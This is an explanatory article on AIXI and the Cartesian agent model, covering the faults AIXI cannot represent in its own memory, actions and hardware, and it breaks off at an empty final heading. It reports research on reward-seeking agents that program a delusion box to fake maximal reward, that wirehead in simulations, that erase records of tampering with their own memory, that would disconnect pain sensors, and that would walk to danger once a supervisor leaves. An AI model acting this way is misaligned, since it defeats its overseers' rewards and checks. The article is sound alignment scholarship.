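# Cartesian agent models and the agent's doubt about its own memory, actions and hardware

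## How AIXI models an agent and its world

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000 to define precisely what it means to act as well as possible in an initially unknown world. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers use it as a limiting case. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues still call it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

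AIXI is a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents that learn from rewards. Like most models in that field, it separates the agent from the world and connects them with a channel in each direction. Such an agent can suspect that its camera is broken, but it has no hypothesis in which its memory is false, its action differs from the one it chose, or the hardware that runs its reasoning has failed. In real agents, including people, all of these parts are inside the world and can be affected by events there.

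### The loop of actions and percepts

At each numbered time step $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. The action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image (Hutter, 2012, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*). The reward might be +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing it and 0 at every other moment. The observation and reward together form a percept, $e_k$. The history before step $t$, written $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$, is the complete, ordered record of the agent's actions and percepts up to that point.

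Two rules drive the loop. The policy, $\pi$, maps a history to an action, or to a probability for each action. The environment, $\nu$, maps a history and the latest action to a probability for each possible percept. Chaining the two gives the probability of any history, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write as

$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\;\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

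The first factor is the probability that the policy picks those actions in response to those percepts. The second is the probability that the environment returns those percepts in response to those actions. The double bar means "given, step by step", so nothing depends on what comes later. Writing the probability as this product already separates the agent from its world. Percepts can change which action the policy picks, because the policy takes them as input, but no term allows the environment to replace one policy with another.

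Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this arrangement to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and does not think that the game is simulating him. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The agent, which is not on any of the tapes, sends actions to the machine through a one-way input tape and receives percepts through a one-way output tape. The machine does its own work on further tapes.

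The agent's aim is reward added up over time. For a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps a plain sum will do. Over an endless life the sum can be infinite, so the usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight. Kim and Lee define the return from step $t$ as

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \ldots)$$

where the factor in front makes the weights add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the next reward has a weight of 0.1, the reward ten steps after it about 0.035, and the first 44 rewards together carry 99 per cent of the total. The value of a policy is its expected return. As Genewein and colleagues note, there is no uniquely correct way to trade near rewards against distant ones, so somebody has to choose.

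### Building AIXI

An agent that knew its environment could calculate the best policy, though the calculation might be very long. AIXI does not know its environment, so Hutter's construction assigns a starting probability to each of a set of candidate environments and chooses actions that do well on average across them.

AIXI's hypothesis class contains every environment that a computer program could generate. This includes noisy environments, which Hutter treats as mixtures of deterministic ones, and, if physics is computable, every physical process, including other people. Many of the programs stall and never produce another percept, so the theory uses semimeasures, which are probability assignments in which the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the interaction stops.

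AIXI gives each program $q$ a starting weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. This weighting is the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Hutter traces the ideas behind it to Epicurus, who advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, and to Ockham, who preferred the simplest.

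Program length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the choice of universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. This choice can seriously harm the agent's performance, though Hutter's earlier *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes the dependence as slight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Jan Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent begins almost certain that departing from a particular policy will bring it zero reward for ever. The agent then has little reason to depart from the policy, so it is unlikely to discover that it was wrong.

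Averaging the candidates by weight gives the mixture environment:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

$\mathcal{M}$ is the hypothesis class, and each environment $\nu$ in it has a starting weight $w(\nu)$. The last term is the probability that $\nu$ returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The "XI" in AIXI is the Greek letter $\xi$ (xi).

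AIXI is the policy with the highest expected return when $\xi$ stands in for the unknown true environment. For a lifetime of $m$ steps, and with programs in place of the $\nu$'s, Hutter writes the choice at step $k$ in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. $U$ is the universal machine, and $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ is what program $q$ outputs when it receives the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs whose output is exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$, which gives the weight of that whole course of events, past and future. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the percepts that might arrive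 at one step, and each $\max$ picks the best action at one step given everything received by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value. This alternation of averaging and maximising is called expectimax, and it assumes that the same agent will be there to make the best choice at every later step.

AIXI needs no separate learning mechanism because the last sum includes only programs that reproduce all past percepts. A program that gets one wrong is permanently excluded.

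In a simple example of the update, the agent plays a game with two buttons, left and right, and its only percept is a reward of 0 or 1. We assume that the hypothesis class contains only three programs.

| Program | Length | Weight | Button that pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | left, always |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | right, always |
| C | 4 bits | 1/16 | left on odd steps, right on even steps |

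The weights add up to 7/16, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. At step 1, the left button gives a reward under A and C, so its expected reward is 5/7, compared with 2/7 for the right button. The agent learns from the reward whether B is the true program, whichever button it presses, so the expected reward at step 2 is 6/7 in both cases. Over a life of two steps, the total expected reward is 11/7 if the agent starts with left and 8/7 if it starts with right.

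The agent presses left and receives 1. Program B would have returned 0, so it is ruled out, and the remaining weights give A a probability of 4/5 and C a probability of 1/5. At step 2 the agent presses left again and receives 0, which rules out A and leaves C with probability 1.

But suppose A was the true program, and at step 2 a fault turned the agent's choice of left into a press of the right button. A correctly returns 0 for right, but the update runs every program on the stored history, which records "left". The agent therefore rules out A and becomes certain of something false. With the full hypothesis class it would not be stuck in this way, since some longer programs describe worlds in which a button misfires, though none describes a fault in the agent.

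### An ideal outside its own hypothesis class

AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. In a particular environment, another agent may well do better. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class. For AIXI, this condition causes trouble as soon as one tries to place the agent in a world.

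AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. Hutter describes it as only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but the program can't determine when it has settled. A world containing AIXI would therefore be uncomputable and fall outside the class of environments AIXI considers. Genewein and colleagues conclude that AIXI can't consider itself or other AIXI agents as part of its environment. One fix is to enlarge the class with reflective oracles, a mathematical device that lets machines answer questions about machines like themselves.

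### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the best-known statement of the contrast, using two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold every game he might be playing in his head, but he is uncertain which one it is. He never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as an indivisible atom that does not change.

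Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store a detailed and accurate model of it, let alone one for every way it might be. She is made of the same material as everything around her, so she may be able to rebuild herself, and other things can rebuild her too. It is also awkward to say that she "chooses" an action, because the action she will take is itself a fact about the world, and she will only ever take one.

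Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. Such agents are also called Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. A Cartesian agent is modelled as standing outside its environment and interacting with it only through actions and percepts. An embedded agent is modelled as part of its environment, which can read, change or even compute the agent. AIXI is Cartesian, and Demski and Garrabrant stress that this is not unusual. The standard method of picking the action that maximises some function assumes that outcomes are a function of actions, with the agent choosing that function's input from outside.

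The difference can settle practical questions, such as whether AIXI would improve itself. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain and guessed that it would probably improve itself, since improvement brings more reward. In the same year, Orseau and Ring (2012) argued in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that AIXI cannot predict changes to its own code or memory, even in principle. Their view fits AIXI's formula better. An agent can want better code only if it has a hypothesis in which its present code leads to worse choices, but the formula assumes that all of AIXI's later choices will be the best ones.

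### Self-corruption

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) adds an influence that the Cartesian model leaves out. The state of the world $s_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$ can change the agent's current policy $\pi_t$ into a different policy $\pi_{t+1}$, which the paper calls policy self-corruption. An unaware agent evaluates a policy by what it would achieve if the agent followed it forever, while an aware agent evaluates it by what would happen if the agent adopted it now, including the chance that something later alters it. AIXI is unaware because it assumes that all its future choices will be perfect.

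In a wider sense, self-corruption is any fault in the agent's own workings, as opposed to its sensors or the outside world. It can occur in four places:

- in memory, when the stored history differs from what the agent did and observed;
- in the action output, when the action carried out differs from the action chosen;
- in the program, when something has altered the rule that turns histories into actions;
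- in the hardware, when the machine that runs the program slows down, makes errors or stops.

AIXI treats its stored history as fact and conditions on it. The symbol $a_k$ stands for both the action the agent selects and the action the environment receives, so the model assumes the two are always the same. It also assumes that the maximisation happens without error, on a computer that has no location and never runs out of time. Orseau and Ring point out in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* that the assumption about memory is unrealistic, because a real agent's memory is part of its environment and the environment can modify it.

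Nobody can build AIXI, but its blind spots may still matter for agents that people can build. Everitt and Hutter argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the Bayesian ideal, so the ideal gives some indication of where capable agents are heading, though they warn against reading too much into it. Hutter also reports that an approximation of AIXI learned Pac-Man, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a very large model to predict internet text can count as a rough approximation of universal prediction, but they leave open how closely today's agents match the rest of AIXI's design.

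Any real approximation of AIXI will store its history and run its computations on physical hardware. If its designers also copy AIXI's assumption that these parts cannot fail, the agent will have no reason to protect them. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring warn that an agent that does not recognise that its computing device or memory might be altered may tend towards very risky behaviour. The standard worry is that such an agent would drop an anvil on its own hardware to see what happened.

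An embedded agent can have the hypotheses that AIXI lacks, but it may then never be certain that it has finished a task. Suppose its task is to put a hundred letters into envelopes, and its memory contains a record of the hundredth. The record could be false, so the agent counts the envelopes. But the same hardware records the count in the same memory, so the count could be false too. Each check might shrink the doubt until it is sensible to stop. Or some doubt might always remain, in which case an agent that cares only about finishing its task would always have a reason to count again. Which of these happens depends on what the agent can doubt about itself and on what cannot fail in its model.

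## Which faults AIXI can represent and which it cannot

AIXI's hypothesis class includes every computable way a percept could be false when it arrives, but it doesn't include the later corruption of a stored percept or a breakdown in the process that chooses AIXI's actions. The claim that AIXI cannot represent its own corruption is therefore correct, but it applies only to those last two faults.

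### False observations

A program in AIXI's class can describe both a world and a faulty sensor that reports on it, and AIXI receives only the sensor's output. Suppose one program predicts the images from a working camera, and a second, ten bits longer, adds that the picture turns upside down at a certain step. The second program starts with 1/1024 of the first one's weight. If the picture turns upside down at that step, the first program fails to predict it and AIXI discards that program, so the ten extra bits no longer count against the second. AIXI can represent a sensor that errs at random in the same way, with a separate deterministic program for each pattern of errors.

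Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), let the agent itself control the falsehood. They placed a device called the delusion box between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action now has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The second part goes to the world, which returns a true observation $o^e_t$. The first part is a program that the box runs on that observation, so that the agent receives

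$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to think the box probably exists, and they ask what four kinds of agent would do with it.

The reinforcement learner, AIXI's type of agent, programs the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. The agent expects an average reward of more than $P$ from using the box and less than $1-P(1-\bar r)$ from leaving it alone, even if a world without a box would give full reward. It therefore starts using the box by the time $P > 1/(2-\bar r)$, which is two thirds if $\bar r$ is 0.5.

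The goal-seeking agent receives its reward once, when its observations show that it has reached the goal, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. If it can fake the right observations in three steps but would need ten to actually reach the goal, it uses the box whenever $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128. The prediction-seeking agent receives reward for predicting its next observation, so it uses the box to produce an easily predicted sequence.

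Ring and Orseau argue that only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many environments as it can, avoids constant use of the box, because the box gives it no information about the world behind it. Their argument covers a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They argue for most of these results without formal proofs.

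The box deceives none of these agents. The three that use it can plan to falsify their observations because they give a high probability to a world in which those observations are false. They use the box because their designers defined success by what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau describe a world with a delusion box as an environment like any other, so AIXI's environment class already contains it.

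*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) reports simulations that agree with this. The simulations test wireheading, in which an agent corrupts its own workings to get maximal reward without doing its task. The agents were approximations of AIXI in grid worlds of 7 to 20 squares a side. In one world, stepping on a blue square replaced every later reward with a number of about $10^{16}$. In others, the square changed what the agent saw, so that every location seemed to hold gold. The agents sometimes failed to wirehead because they had limited computing power, but they wireheaded consistently when their planning horizon was long enough. The paper also diagrams an agent that edits its own stored beliefs, but the simulations cover only faults in rewards and observations.

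### Four exclusions and their places in the formula

AIXI's formula contains four assumptions that prevent it from representing faults in itself. Three of them involve the last sum, which adds up the weights of the programs that fit the history:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

| What AIXI takes for granted | Where the formula assumes it |
|---|---|
| The stored history is what happened | The condition under the last sum, which requires an exact match with the stored percepts |
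| A working chooser produced the past actions | The actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ appear only as inputs to $U$ |
| Its later actions will be the best available | Every $\max$ after the first choice |
| Nothing in the world computes what AIXI computes | The range of $q$, which covers programs only |

**The stored history.** Hutter describes AIXI as having perfect memory, and the exact match required under the last sum depends on it.

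In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent and the environment each have work tapes that the other cannot access, and they interact only through one-way tapes that carry actions and percepts. An environment can therefore represent a faulty sensor by writing a false symbol on the percept tape, but it cannot represent a memory fault, because that would require changing a symbol the agent has already read.

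**Past actions.** The reason that past actions say nothing about the chooser is easier to see in a more general rule. Suppose an agent allows that a single fault may have altered its record just before it consulted it. On finding the record $m$, it would give each environment $\nu$ a weight

$$w(\nu\mid m)\;\propto\;w(\nu)\sum_{h}c(m\mid h)\;\pi(a\,\|\,e)\;\nu(e\,\|\,a)$$

The sum runs over every history $h$ that might really have happened, with actions $a$ and percepts $e$. The factor $c(m\mid h)$ is the probability that the fault turned $h$ into $m$. The other two factors are the probabilities that the agent's policy chose those actions and that the environment returned those percepts.

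AIXI's rule is the special case in which $c$ is 1 when $m$ equals $h$ and 0 otherwise. Only one term of the sum is left. In that term, $\pi(a\,\|\,e)$ is the same for every environment, so it cancels, leaving

$$w(\nu\mid h)\;\propto\;w(\nu)\;\nu(e\,\|\,a)$$

AIXI's hypotheses do not differ about the agent's policy. If they did, for example if in one of them an electrical surge had damaged the part that chooses actions, the policy factor would stay in the rule.

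Suppose AIXI's record shows that it unplugged its own camera yesterday, which its policy would never do. AIXI uses the record only to infer which worlds would return those percepts after that action, whereas an engineer reading the log would suspect a fault in the agent. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the argument that AIXI's predictions converge on the truth. When he evaluates a policy that disagrees with the recorded actions, he replaces the policy's past outputs with those actions and leaves its future outputs unchanged.

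**Future actions.** AIXI assumes it will choose its later actions as planned, which can reduce its reward. Suppose pressing a switch gives a reward of 0.5 immediately but makes the agent choose at random for the next ten steps. At each of those steps, one button gives 1 and another gives 0, and AIXI knows which is which. It presses the switch because it expects 10.5 if it does and 10 if it doesn't, but on average it will receive only 5.5. AIXI could learn to leave the switch alone if its record contained the presses it had intended, because a program in which the buttons misfire after the switch is pressed would then fit the history.

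In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which requires changing this part of the formula. In their version, the code returned by the environment, which may be the original or something worse, computes each later action from the history.

One proposed repair is to let AIXI watch its own hardware. Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* considers a scanner that passes over the agent's transistors and reports their states as percepts. AIXI would learn to predict these reports, perhaps very well. Bensinger replies that AIXI would still expect all its future actions to come from updating on its present memories, because the equation fixes how those actions arise. The scanner would give AIXI more data, but not the missing hypothesis that its actions could arise in another way.

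**Computing power.** The environments in AIXI's class are lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate their probabilities with estimates that only rise toward the true values. AIXI has to compare the values of different actions, and the action that seems best can change back and forth as the estimates improve. *On the Computability of AIXI* proves that exact AIXI is by default not limit-computable, although a version that comes within a small margin of the best value is. Both versions are harder to compute than the environments they consider, so the process that generates AIXI's history lies outside its class, as Wyeth and Hutter note.

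### The Cartesian split and the computing power

The first three exclusions come from the Cartesian split, and they remain even when the agent has modest computing power. The agent with two buttons and three programs needed only a page of arithmetic, yet it still treated its stored history as fact and assumed its later choices would be the best ones.

The fourth limit comes from computing power. Reflective oracles can remove it by allowing environments that are as hard to compute as the agent, but they change only which environments are in the class. An agent that still conditions on its stored history and maximises at every later step has no hypothesis in which its own memory or action selection fails.

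The fourth exclusion also remains when the agent is made computable. Hutter's computable version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per cycle. AIXI*tl* itself takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. Even when $l$ is only 20, that is about a million times the limit $t$ for each program. AIXI*tl* is therefore too large to be one of its own hypotheses, as Bensinger points out.

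The distinction between faults AIXI can and cannot represent matters more for a real machine. A world containing a finite computer is computable, so AIXI's hypothesis class includes worlds where a computer with a failing memory chip runs a rough approximation of AIXI. AIXI could predict which of that computer's records would change and what the computer would then do. But even if that computer were AIXI's own, AIXI would have no hypothesis in which the history it is conditioning on is stored on that chip.

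This partly answers a question Hutter left open in 2012, whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm. AIXI can have an approximate model of the machine that runs it, but it cannot use that model to question its own reasoning.

### A memory fault mistaken for something else

An agent that cannot doubt its memory has to explain a memory fault in some other way. The following example uses invented probabilities.

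An agent is putting letters into envelopes, and a counter shows it how many envelopes are in the tray. There are 99 in the tray, and the counter correctly reads 99 twice. Between the readings, a memory fault changes the first record to 100. After the second reading, the agent's history contains 100 followed by 99.

The agent starts with a 99 per cent probability that the count stays the same between the readings and a 1 per cent probability that it drops by one. It thinks each reading has a 1 per cent chance of being one too high and is otherwise correct. It treats all possible starting counts as equally likely. The table compares AIXI's reasoning with that of an agent that also allows a 5 per cent chance that a memory fault raised the first record by one.

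| Explanation | AIXI | Agent that can doubt its memory |
|---|---|---|
| 99 envelopes throughout, first reading one too high | 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0098, or 50% | 0.0098 × 0.95 = 0.0093, or 14% |
| A drop from 100 to 99, both readings correct | 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0098, or 50% | 0.0098 × 0.95 = 0.0093, or 14% |
| 99 envelopes throughout, both readings correct, first record altered | No such hypothesis | 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0485, or 72% |

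The table leaves out explanations that need more unlikely events than these, because they make up less than 0.02 per cent of either agent's total.

AIXI divides its belief evenly between two events that never happened. Counting again leaves the odds even, because both explanations put 99 envelopes in the tray now and so predict the same further readings.

The error does little harm to the letters, since either agent will add one more envelope, but it affects what the agent guards against next. AIXI has equal reason to look for a thief and to replace the sensor, and no reason to test its memory. Suppose it then finds reliable video showing 99 envelopes in the tray at the time of the first reading. AIXI rules out the drop and becomes almost certain that the sensor misread, although the sensor is working perfectly. On the same evidence, the other agent raises its probability of a memory fault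 to 84 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumed 5 per cent probability of a memory fault. If it were only 0.1 per cent, the second agent would give that explanation a probability of about 5 per cent, and its other beliefs would be close to AIXI's. Ignoring memory faults makes little difference when memory is much more reliable than the sensors and nobody is tampering with it. Even an agent that suspects its memory may be unable to tell whether it has been altered, since Orseau and Ring prove that some alterations are undetectable even with infinite computing power.

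The mistake is more serious if the fault recurs. Suppose it raises one record in twenty, but only after the record is several steps old. AIXI's history then looks like the output of a sensor that reads too high one time in twenty, so AIXI expects about one in twenty of its next readings to be too high, although every reading arrives correct. The fault then alters one in twenty of these readings too, before AIXI can learn from them that the sensor works.

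## Damage and death: would AIXI destroy its own hardware?

Damage to the machine that runs AIXI could stop the agent from working, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which its reasoning depends on that machine. Some critics conclude that AIXI might destroy the machine as an experiment.

### The anvil problem

The best-known version of this worry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about and researches AI risk. He predicted, in a remark quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*, that AIXI and its computable version AIXI*tl* would at some point drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens". He reasoned that neither agent can conceive of an outside event changing the computation it performs.

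AIXI's formula supports that reason, but the reason alone isn't enough to establish the prediction. AIXI drops the anvil only if it expects more reward from doing so. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step, where the maximum is 1. It gives probability $p$ to a world in which smashing its computer permanently raises the reward to 1, and otherwise expects the loss of equipment to cut the reward to 0.6. It then smashes the computer only if $0.1p > 0.3(1-p)$, or $p > 3/4$. An agent that earns 0.2 and otherwise expects a drop to 0.1 would smash it if $p$ exceeded 1/9. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much reward AIXI already earns and what it has learned about smashed machines. Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI at the University of Waterloo, accepts that we can't assume AIXI would learn to protect itself, but he points out that this doesn't prove it would destroy itself.

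Bensinger gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, and a character who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky. Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience after the anvil lands. Bensinger's character answers that if AIXI has only known a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it knows that its camera lens gets dirty, it might expect a clearer view with the camera out of the way.

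He argues that people do better because they think of themselves as one mind among many. They see others die or suffer brain damage and conclude that the same could happen to them. AIXI can predict what an anvil does to another machine, but it has no rule for applying that prediction to its own reasoning.

A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, itaibn0, proposed a test case. AIXI runs on several machines in different cities, which share all their data. Whenever one breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. It could learn from this that losing a machine reduces its reward, and so protect the last one without any concept of death. Bensinger replied to a similar case that AIXI would still treat the machine as a tool and would not expect any damage unlike what it had already experienced. The two positions are compatible, because AIXI could learn in this way to guard its machines against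 anvils, but not against a fault that left them running and changed how they reasoned.

### Training AIXI to avoid danger

Xia mainly proposes teaching AIXI the caution it can't work out for itself. A supervisor would lower the reward a little as AIXI starts to lift the anvil, and raise it as AIXI moves away from the rim of a volcano. Bensinger replies that some dangers come without warning. A supervisor can easily punish a robot for going near cliffs if its job is to cure cancer, but a robot that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement would destroy it.

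He also doubts that AIXI would learn the right lesson, because it would learn to predict what its supervisors punish and would have no reason to avoid a danger they overlooked. Small punishments might not deter it if it suspected a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. To outweigh that suspicion, the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could still earn, and avoiding it might then dominate everything AIXI did. AIXI would also notice that punishments come only when a supervisor's hand is near the button. Once the supervisor left, it could walk to the edge and confirm that no punishment came.

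Xia also suggests making small, safe changes to the hardware during training. For example, an engineer could hold a magnet to a fuse, which slows AIXI's right arm. Over many such trials, AIXI would learn how its body depends on its parts. Bensinger thinks this would fail for memory, because if AIXI tampers with its recent memories and erases the record of having done so, it can't learn from being punished for it.

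Xia also suggests putting AIXI through a period of simulated hell before giving it a body, so that it expects to return there if the body breaks. Bensinger expects this false belief either to distort AIXI's other beliefs or to be abandoned when AIXI tests it.

These objections do not rule out training AIXI to avoid ordinary hazards. Supervisors know about anvils and cliffs, and AIXI is very good at generalising from examples. The objections are stronger for hazards the supervisors have not thought of, where the agent would need to understand its own workings.

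### Can AIXI expect its percepts to end?

Xia then proposes adding programs that halt to the hypothesis class, so that AIXI can predict an end. Bensinger replies that such programs are longer than programs that continue. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program that fits AIXI's past and halts when the anvil lands is 20 bits longer than the shortest one that continues. Both fit the past equally well, so AIXI considers continuing about a million times likelier. Bensinger compares this to someone who has burned himself repeatedly on a toaster one morning. That person has reason to expect another burn, but little reason to expect that the universe will end if he tries again.

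In a comment added years later, Wyeth pointed out that *The Problem with AIXI* overlooks programs already in AIXI's hypothesis class that stop producing percepts without a halt instruction. Such a program runs forever without any further output, and Wyeth sees no reason why it could not sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis.

Two other commenters disagreed about which programs are shorter. Cyan argued that a program predicting experience after the anvil must treat the piece of the universe that does AIXI's computing as special, which makes the program longer. Itaibn0 replied that every program in AIXI's class already has to single out that piece, since it must specify where AIXI's percepts come from and where its actions go.

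Neither of them calculated any program lengths, but Cyan's point has some merit. Consider a program that simulates the physical world and reads AIXI's percepts from the registers of a simulated computer. When the simulated anvil crushes the registers, the program needs no extra rule to stop returning sensible percepts. It might return nothing or garbage, and some of the garbage could look like high reward. So Bensinger may be wrong that a program predicting an end is always longer than some program that keeps predicting percepts.

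AIXI could also avoid destroying its hardware without predicting its own end. If it expected zero reward forever after the anvil fell, it would have the same reason to avoid the anvil. Bensinger doubts that it would expect even this, because every run of zeros in its past has eventually ended.

### Souls, parents and pain

Hutter does not think the anvil problem would matter in practice. Wyeth reports in the comments on *The Problem with AIXI* that Hutter expects an agent to build a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as a person sees his hand holding the pen. The model might leave out only the part of the hardware that produces and stores the agent's actions. Hutter has also told Wyeth that people were dualists for much of history, believing in an immaterial soul, and mostly got along fine.

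The comparison with souls is weaker than it first appears, because believing in a soul seems to have little influence on how people respond to danger, whereas AIXI acts exactly on the assumptions in its formula. Another commenter, V_V, noted that religious people wear helmets where heavy objects might fall and go to hospital when they are ill. Pain, fear and parents also protect people, whatever they believe. Cyan remarked that his own children would have maimed or killed themselves long ago without constant watching.

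Wyeth partly agrees with Hutter. He thinks AIXI would need some modification and early guidance from engineers, and he has proposed a variant that recalculates its past actions.

In a separate dispute about pain, a commenter called Peterdjones described it as an imperfect channel of negative reward that still trains most people out of suicidal stupidity. He thought AIXI needed nothing more, because an AIXI that destroys itself only wastes money. Bensinger answered that pain does not stop people from texting while driving. He also distinguished mistakes caused by too little data from those caused by a bad starting distribution. More experience corrects the first kind, but it can't give the agent a hypothesis it never had.

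Some people who cannot feel pain walk on a damaged foot until it becomes septic, even though they know as well as anyone that bodies break. This suggests that understanding alone protects people poorly against small injuries that build up. But pain gives no warning of carbon monoxide, which people avoid because they know what it does.

Engineers could give AIXI a form of pain by wiring sensors in its robot body to lower the reward. This would answer one of Bensinger's objections, because the sensors would keep working after the supervisor left. But AIXI would have an incentive to disconnect them, just as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner has an incentive to fake its reward.

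### Missing probability as an estimate of death

AIXI's mathematics already contains something that looks like a chance of dying, because the probabilities in a semimeasure may fall short of 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it dies at that step:

$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1-\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

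If only two percepts are possible after an action, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the agent receives no percept and dies. This is called death because a policy takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. Without a new percept the policy has no input, so the agent never acts again.

Martin and colleagues show that dying in this sense has the same value as entering a state that gives zero reward for ever. They add a death percept to the environment, with a reward of 0 and a probability equal to the shortfall. Once it arrives, it repeats at every later step. The probabilities now sum to 1, and the terms this adds to a policy's value are all multiplied by 0, so every policy keeps the same value. An agent can therefore weigh death correctly without representing it explicitly, though the designer has also set the value of death at zero,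 perhaps without noticing.

This result weights each reward by the probability of living long enough to receive it. Hutter's one-line formula for a life of $m$ steps instead counts only programs that return all $m$ percepts, so it leaves out any program that stops early, including the rewards that program gave before it stopped.

The fixed zero makes the agent's behaviour depend on where the reward scale starts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment that makes this easy to calculate. The agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives that number as its reward, but action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$. The two constant policies are worth

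$$V(\text{always }1)=\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot 1=1,\qquad V(\text{always }2)=\sum_{t\ge1}2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

so an agent that knows the environment plays safe. Now subtract 3 from both rewards, which makes them −2 and −1. Always choosing action 1 is worth −2, and always choosing action 2 is worth −1/3, because death soon cuts the losses short. If nothing could end the interaction, the subtraction would lower both values by 3 and leave their order unchanged.

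Martin and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it always takes such an action when one exists.

They tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous and that designers would have to give it a reasonably safe way to die. The device would also work only if the agent could tell which action ends its percepts, and the anvil problem is a reason to doubt that AIXI could.

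### Survival as evidence of safety

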